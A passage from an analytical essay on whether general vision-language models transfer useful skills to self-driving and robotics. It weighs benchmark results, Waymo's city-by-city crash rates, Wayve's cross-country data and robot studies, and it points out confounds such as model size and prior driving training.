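This benefit seems to come from shared perception rather than shared planning. The vision-language model supplied information about the scene to a planner trained on driving data, and that planner chose the path. The other system had a planner of the same design. The experiment was therefore a weak test of any useful planning skills the general model might have had.

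We also can't credit all of the benefit to general knowledge, because the vision-language model was much larger and had already had extra training on driving material. Size makes a big difference in this test. Replacing the vision-only network with a smaller version of itself reduced the score from 88.88 to 85.62, a larger drop than the gap between the two main systems. The researchers had good practical reasons to compare the two as developers would normally use them, but that leaves several possible causes for the gap.

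Specialised systems are still competitive. On the same test, iPad, a planner that doesn't use a language model, scored 91.7, higher than almost all of the systems that do. The exception, at 92.10, was a combination that Ang and colleagues built, in which a third network chose between paths from both of their systems and blends of the two.

They also built a faster version that uses the vision-language model in only about 15% of scenes, when the vision-only system's path looks doubtful. It scored 91.00, slightly more than using the vision-language model every time, and cut the average delay from about 280 milliseconds to 150. At 30 mph, that reduces the distance the car travels during the delay from nearly four metres to two. Most scenes apparently don't need the vision-language model, which fits the earlier distinction between keeping to a lane and choosing between different ways to continue.

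Other experiments suggest that general training isn't enough. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) reports that its system did worse when the vision-language model skipped driving-specific training, or when that model's weights were kept fixed while the rest of the system learned. *Less is More* (2025) describes a system that starts with a pretrained vision-language model and trains it only on driving. The paper says the design has the potential to generalise across domains, but also that general models are poorly matched to driving because they were made to produce words rather than smooth, precise movements.

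Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, also builds on a general vision-language model and explains its decisions in words. Nvidia reported that it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. This controlled comparison tests whether written reasoning helps. To test whether the general model's earlier training helps, Nvidia would have needed a copy with random starting weights.

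### Driving without driving-specific training

The hardest test is whether a general model can drive a car without being trained to. In 2023, Licheng Wen and colleagues showed driving scenes to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It often described them well and gave sensible reasons for its decisions, but it confused left and right, misread traffic lights and struggled to locate objects. In 2025, Zhijie Qiao and colleagues asked twelve vision-language models to predict the path a car should take. They too found that the models understood scenes much better than they planned movements.

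These models are far out of date, so the results don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do. The pattern resembles what METR found with computer use, where models identified the right button to press but missed it. A newer model may have a better sense of space, but it would still have to make decisions several times a second. Even GPT-6 Astra did far worse at small games that kept running while it decided.

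It is also hard to ensure that a general model has had no driving-specific training. Its training data probably included the highway code, many discussions of driving and many photographs taken from cars. If such a model drove well, this would show that it didn't need separate training in driving, but not that it had worked out how to drive from other skills.

### New cities, roads and vehicles

Near transfer is easier to find. Waymo's crash rates are similar in all five cities for which it publishes comparisons, although it has driven far more in some than in others:

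| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's public service reached Austin and Atlanta only in 2025, but Austin has the lowest crash rate of the five cities, and Atlanta's is slightly lower than Los Angeles's. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, so it could easily change. If Waymo had to learn each city from nothing, we would expect clearly higher crash rates in the newer ones.

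The figures don't show how much of the skill transferred and how much Waymo added locally. Waymo maps a city and tests its cars there before it carries passengers without a driver, and the published mileage begins only after that. To measure transfer, we would need to know how the cars performed on their first day in Atlanta and how many hours of local driving they needed to reach the standard they had already met in Phoenix.

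The British company Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving data had brought a system trained mainly in Britain up to its British standard, even though Americans drive on the other side of the road. This is the right sort of measurement, but it comes from the company's own tests. Wayve would also have to train a copy of the system without the British data to show how many hours of American data the British training had saved.

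*The Tracker Shows a Collapse* argues that Tesla's system has an advantage because it learns from roads everywhere and so improves in every region at once. The post presents its state-by-state projections as direct evidence, but they apply the same national growth rate to each state's current figure, so they assume the uniform improvement they are supposed to demonstrate. The current figures do vary, and the post places California and Oregon behind most other states.

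A new kind of road can be harder for a self-driving car than a new city. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles on Californian streets before they carried passengers on the state's freeways, which have no cyclists and few pedestrians. Much of their skill evidently carried over, since the company ran the freeway service for months. But the cars repeatedly misjudged closed lanes and ramps, where they had to recognise closures in a different setting from city streets.

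### From cars to robots

Tesla says that its work on cars helps with its humanoid robot, Optimus. When the company showed a prototype in 2022, its engineers said the robot used the same kind of vision network as the cars, with newly collected training data. By the distinctions set out earlier, this is one method producing two sets of skills. Reusing the method may save engineers a lot of time, but it doesn't show that learning to drive helps a network learn to control a robot's hands faster.

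In 2025, Xiaomi trained a single vision-language model on material about both robots and driving, and reported that training on each subject improved performance on the other. The tests covered skills such as judging where objects are, predicting what will happen next and planning a task. Improvements in judging where objects are could come from better perception alone, and answering questions about a scene is much easier than controlling a machine in it.

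In a more controlled study published the year before, Jonathan Yang and colleagues trained one network to control robot arms, drones, four-legged robots and wheeled robots. Adding data from mobile robots made the arms better at reaching for things, but only when the camera was on the arm's wrist, so that moving the hand towards a cup looked much like driving towards a building. The mobile robots were small and not road cars, but the result suggests that driving data might teach a robot how its view changes as it approaches a target. That skill is useful to share between robots, but it is far from one that would also help with choosing a chess move.
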